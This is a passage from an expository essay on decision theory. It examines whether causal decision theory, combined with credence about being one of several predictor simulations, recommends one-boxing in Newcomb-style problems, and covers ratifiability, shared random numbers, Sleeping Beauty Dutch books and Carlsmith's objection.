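If the agent is certain to take one box, *p* is 1 and the first part is zero, because the other two runs would outvote any single run that took both. One-boxing then loses $250 on average, so certain one-boxing is not ratifiable.

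The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983 and both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The other two runs then disagree just often enough for the two parts of the formula to cancel, so this policy is ratifiable. It pays eight cents more on average than always taking one box. With more runs, the best policy takes both boxes more often.

| Independent runs | Credence in being simulated | Best chance of one-boxing | Average payoff |
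|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | 75% | 99.983% | $1,000,000.08 |
| 5 | 83% | 99.42% | $1,000,003.87 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 98.04% | $1,000,014.67 |

These sums are trivial for an agent who can randomise so finely, but with three runs, an agent who cannot randomise at all ends up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Its only options are to take one box with certainty or both with certainty, and only the second policy is ratifiable. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that problems like the absent-minded driver's can require an agent to randomise. Cooper and colleagues add that without randomisation, CDT may have no ratifiable policy, or only policies that guarantee a loss.

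One-boxing with certainty becomes ratifiable if hardware faults give each of the predictor's three runs its own small chance, above about 1 in 6,000, of reporting the wrong answer. The other two reports then disagree often enough for the remaining one to matter. The philosopher Schwarz describes similar faults in *The three pilots problem for CDT*, where a spaceship has three pilots who work independently because cosmic rays occasionally make a pilot issue random commands.

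### Two runs that must agree

Suppose the predictor runs the agent twice, again with independent random numbers, and fills the opaque box only if the agent takes one box in both runs. The chance of a full box is then *p*². Let the prize be $1,000 and the sure sum $1,500. Always taking both boxes then pays $1,500, and always taking one pays $1,000.

An agent who expects always to take one box has a credence of 2/3 that it is a simulation. If it is, it expects the other simulation to take one box, so its own choice decides whether the box is full. It takes one box because 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $667 is more than 1/3 × $1,500 = $500. One-boxing is therefore ratifiable even though it costs the agent $500. Two-boxing is also ratifiable, because the box would stay empty if only one simulation took one box.

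Each run gets credit for the whole $1,000, so the credited effects add up to $2,000, twice the true total. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that CDT's estimates are a first-order approximation, which can be badly wrong about policies far from the current one. Here, linear extrapolation from certain one-boxing puts the payoff of certain two-boxing at $500, when the true payoff is $1,500. The error grows with the number of runs. If the predictor required a hundred runs to agree, an agent who expected to take one box would give up a sure $99,999 for a prize of $1,000.

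Picking the best ratifiable policy is easy when *p* is the only unknown, but it can be very hard in larger problems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* reports that it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a target payoff or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin, so no known fast method always works.

None of this happens with one simulation. The payoff is then the sum of two separate parts, the prize if the simulation takes one box and the sure sum if the original takes both. Conitzer proves that in such additive games, a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest expected payoff, as judged in advance. This result fails under majority and unanimity rules because the value of one run's choice depends on what the other runs do.

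### Three runs in lockstep

If the three runs in the majority vote use the same random numbers, they start in the same state and always make the same choice, so the chance of a full box is *p*. With the usual sums, the best policy is to take one box every time, which brings $1,000,000.

An agent who counts three separate locations, and imagines changing its choice in only one of them, never sees a reason to take one box. The other two runs always agree with each other, so they outvote the run that changes. The simulated choice therefore makes no difference (*d* is 0), and one-boxing loses 1/4 × $1,000 = $250 on average. The agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000. Unlike the agent facing independent runs, it cannot avoid this result by randomising, because the other two runs agree whatever *p* is.

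Counting the three runs as one location solves the problem. The weight *w* is then 1, the choice fully determines the prediction, and the expected gain from one-boxing is $499,500, as with a single simulation.

An agent would be mistaken to count three locations while also supposing that a choice in any of them changes all three. The product of *w* and *d* would then be 3, and the agent would take one box for any prize above $333. With a prize of $500, it would get $500 instead of the $1,000 it could get by taking both boxes. Someone who accepts Duplication can still count three experiences by dividing the effect among them, as with the double computer.

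### When the original shares the random numbers

The theorems showing that the best policy is ratifiable assume that the original and the simulations draw their random numbers independently. Cooper and colleagues show in an appendix that the theorems can fail without this assumption. Their example adapts a problem from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021).

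An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or may take neither. The predictor has already simulated the agent once. If the simulation took a box, the predictor put $3 in the other one. If the simulation took neither, the predictor put $3 in a box chosen at random.

With independent draws, the best policy is to take each box with equal probability. The agent then finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy.

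If the simulation and the original share their random numbers, the original takes the same box as the simulation, which is the empty one. Taking a box therefore always loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. If it is the original, the $3 is in a random box, and taking one would gain 50 cents on average. If it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the original will not take a box. As long as the agent gives any credence to being the original, it prefers to take a box, so the best policy is not ratifiable.

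Changing the agent's expectations about its own behaviour does not help. Suppose the agent thinks it is at least as likely to take box 1 as box 2. If it is the original, box 2 has at least an even chance of holding the money, so taking box 2 is better than taking nothing. If it is the simulation, taking box 2 is at least as good as anything else. Cooper and colleagues conclude that there may be no beliefs under which CDT chooses the best policy.

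This limit is more serious than the one set by the demon with the poisoned wine, because here the predictor only has to know which random numbers the agent will use. If the agent is a computer program, a copy of its random seed would be enough.

### Changing one run or all of them

These cases depend on what an agent should imagine when it considers choosing differently. Under CDT it imagines changing only its present act, while under EDT, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* defines it, it imagines changing its act at every point it cannot tell apart from the present one. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* objects that CDT makes Beauty treat her other waking self as free to make any decision.

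In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose as though it were settling the output of its decision function, and so the output of every physical copy of that function. On their view, the three lockstep runs and the original all change together. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn also argues for one-boxing but stays within CDT. He uses models that show how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its act. If a predictor copied those states into three computers, one could regard the states as a common cause of all three choices.

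However, changing every run at once is not always right. In another appendix, Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that runs four independent simulations in a similar game with two boxes. If all four take the same box, the predictor puts the money in the other one. If all four take neither, it puts the money in a random box. Otherwise, it leaves both boxes empty. The best policy is to take a box about 5% of the time and to favour one of the boxes by roughly four to one.

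Suppose the agent favours box 1 and assumes that, if it is a simulation, its choice changes all four runs together. Making them all take box 2 would put the money in box 1, where the original is more likely to look. If the agent is the original, box 2 is also better, because the four simulations are more likely to agree on box 1. The agent therefore always wants to switch to box 2, and the best policy is not ratifiable. If the agent assumes instead that it changes only one run, the reasons for each choice balance. A simulation's choice then matters only when the other three agree, and they agree more often on box 1, so a simulation does more good by taking box 1, which offsets the original's reason to take box 2.

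A workable rule is to count each independent draw as one location. Three runs with separate random numbers then count as three locations, and three runs in lockstep count as one. This gives the right result in both cases and keeps the agent from crediting the same effect to several runs.

An agent who is certain to take one box does not use random numbers, so independent runs and lockstep runs go through the same steps and give the same answers. Yet the rule sets the agent's credence in being simulated at 3/4 for independent runs and 1/2 for lockstep runs. The difference depends on what the runs would do under another policy, much as Bostrom's insulated wires differ only in what would happen with other inputs. A defender can answer that the chance of a full box depends on *p* differently in the two cases, so whether the runs are independent does affect how the prediction depends on the agent.

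The other weakness is that if shared random numbers make three simulations count as one location, they should also make a simulation and the original count as one when those two share them. In the game with the $3, this gives the right choice, because the agent sees that taking a box always loses $1. But the agent can then no longer divide its credence between the original and the simulation. It is choosing for both at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

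### A sure loss for thirders

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept individually although together they guarantee a loss. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz works through one of several proposed for Sleeping Beauty. It targets halfers who follow CDT, and he credits it to Hitchcock. Beauty pays $65 for a bet that returns $140 on Tails, and at each waking she pays $40 for a bet that returns $100 on Heads. If the coin lands Heads, she gains $60 on the Heads bet and loses $65 on the Tails bet. If it lands Tails, she gains $75 on the Tails bet and loses $80 on the Heads bets over two wakings, so she loses $5 either way.

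Thirders who follow EDT have the opposite problem. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a Dutch book by Briggs, simplified here by omitting a few pennies from the payoffs. Before the experiment, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on Heads and loses $15 on Tails. At each waking, she accepts a bet that loses $20 on Heads and wins $5 on Tails. She gives Tails a probability of 2/3 and counts the $5 twice, because she will accept the bet at both wakings if the coin lands Tails. The waking bet therefore looks fair, and the omitted pennies make it attractive, but she again loses $5 however the coin lands.

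In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) uses a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem to construct a sure loss for agents who combine CDT with thirding, the combination on which the simulation argument relies. CDT loses with halfing too, so he blames CDT itself, because it lets the value of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence the agent's choice. He also combines his result with Briggs's to argue for halfing.

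The game with the $3 illustrates his diagnosis. Suppose the original and the simulation share random numbers, and the agent expects to take either box with equal probability. Assuming it is the original, it thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box and expects to gain 50 cents. If it is the simulation, all its choices are equally good. If it gives equal credence to being the original and being the simulation, it therefore expects to gain 25 cents by taking a box, and its policy is ratifiable. But it loses $1 every time, which it could have avoided by taking neither box. The expected gain comes entirely from cases where the original and the simulation take different boxes, which cannot happen.

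Conitzer limits how widely such an argument can apply by showing that a thirder who follows CDT is safe from a Dutch book if three conditions hold. She must know in advance which bets she will face and remember them. Her bets must not affect later wakings or the outcomes of other bets. And she must face the same bet whenever her situation looks the same. Newcomb's problem with one simulation is similarly safe because its two parts add up, but a vote among several runs is not.

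A more basic reply is that a sure loss doesn't always show that the agent is irrational. Schwarz compares Beauty to someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a clone. Both players would do better if both refused the bet, but neither can bring that about, and each does better by accepting, whatever the other does. He makes the point about halfers, but it doesn't depend on halfing. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues similarly for EDT that an agent who could commit before the experiment would refuse the losing combination, but an agent who never had that chance has no reason to choose as if it had.

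These replies may answer the charge that CDT is inconsistent, but they do not help someone who wants CDT to take one box. The same reasoning excuses an ordinary two-boxer, who also does the best they can with a prediction they cannot change. Anyone who appeals to self-locating credence to win the million has already accepted that a policy's results matter, so they cannot easily dismiss the fact that a policy always loses.

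Korzukhin's argument does not show that EDT is safe either. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) gives a variant in which EDT leads both halfers and thirders to a sure loss. The variant assumes that Beauty's act is evidence about what she would do even when her information is not exactly the same. One could reject that assumption, but without something like it, EDT would not recommend cooperating with a twin who wears a different-coloured hat.

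### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith argues that being unsure whether one is a simulation cannot rescue CDT, even in cases where simulations do not vote. He grants that the simulation argument can work if its assumptions hold, but he thinks CDT gives the wrong answer when they don't.

His main example has two identical, deterministic computer programs in separate rooms. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They are certain to make the same choice, so they will get $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. Even if a program does not know which of the two it is, it gains $1,000 by taking the money in either room. CDT therefore recommends taking the $1,000 however the program divides its credence between the rooms.

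Carlsmith adds that the programs could know exactly who they are, one by its blue hat and the other by its red one, and still make the same choice. A predictor might also work from the agent's genes without simulating anyone. He says he is convinced to take one box by imagining practice rounds with play money, not by doubt about being simulated. In these rounds, the opaque box is full every time he takes one box and empty every time he takes both. By the time the real money appears, he would feel that he knew what each choice leads to.

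The best reply to the example of the two programs is to settle whose money matters before asking where the agent is. Cooper and colleagues do this in their twins example, where Dorothea values only her own payoff even when she supposes she might be making Theodora's choice. If the agent values the first program's money and gives equal credence to being each program, sending the money has an expected gain of $499,500, the same as one-boxing against a single simulation. The same method covers the hats example if the agent ignores what it sees, and predictions from genes if the agent gives some credence to being the prediction.

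The reply works mathematically, but it changes the problem. Carlsmith's agent cares only about itself, so if it turns out to be the second program, it has no interest in the first one's money. The hats also raise the same difficulty as the prisoners' different shoes.

A defender could use self-locating credence only for predictors that really simulate the agent, as Aaronson's original argument did. Carlsmith's examples do not count against this narrower claim, but the game with the $3 does. It contains an exact simulation that cares about the original's money and cannot tell itself apart from the original, yet no credence in being the simulation makes CDT recommend leaving the boxes alone.
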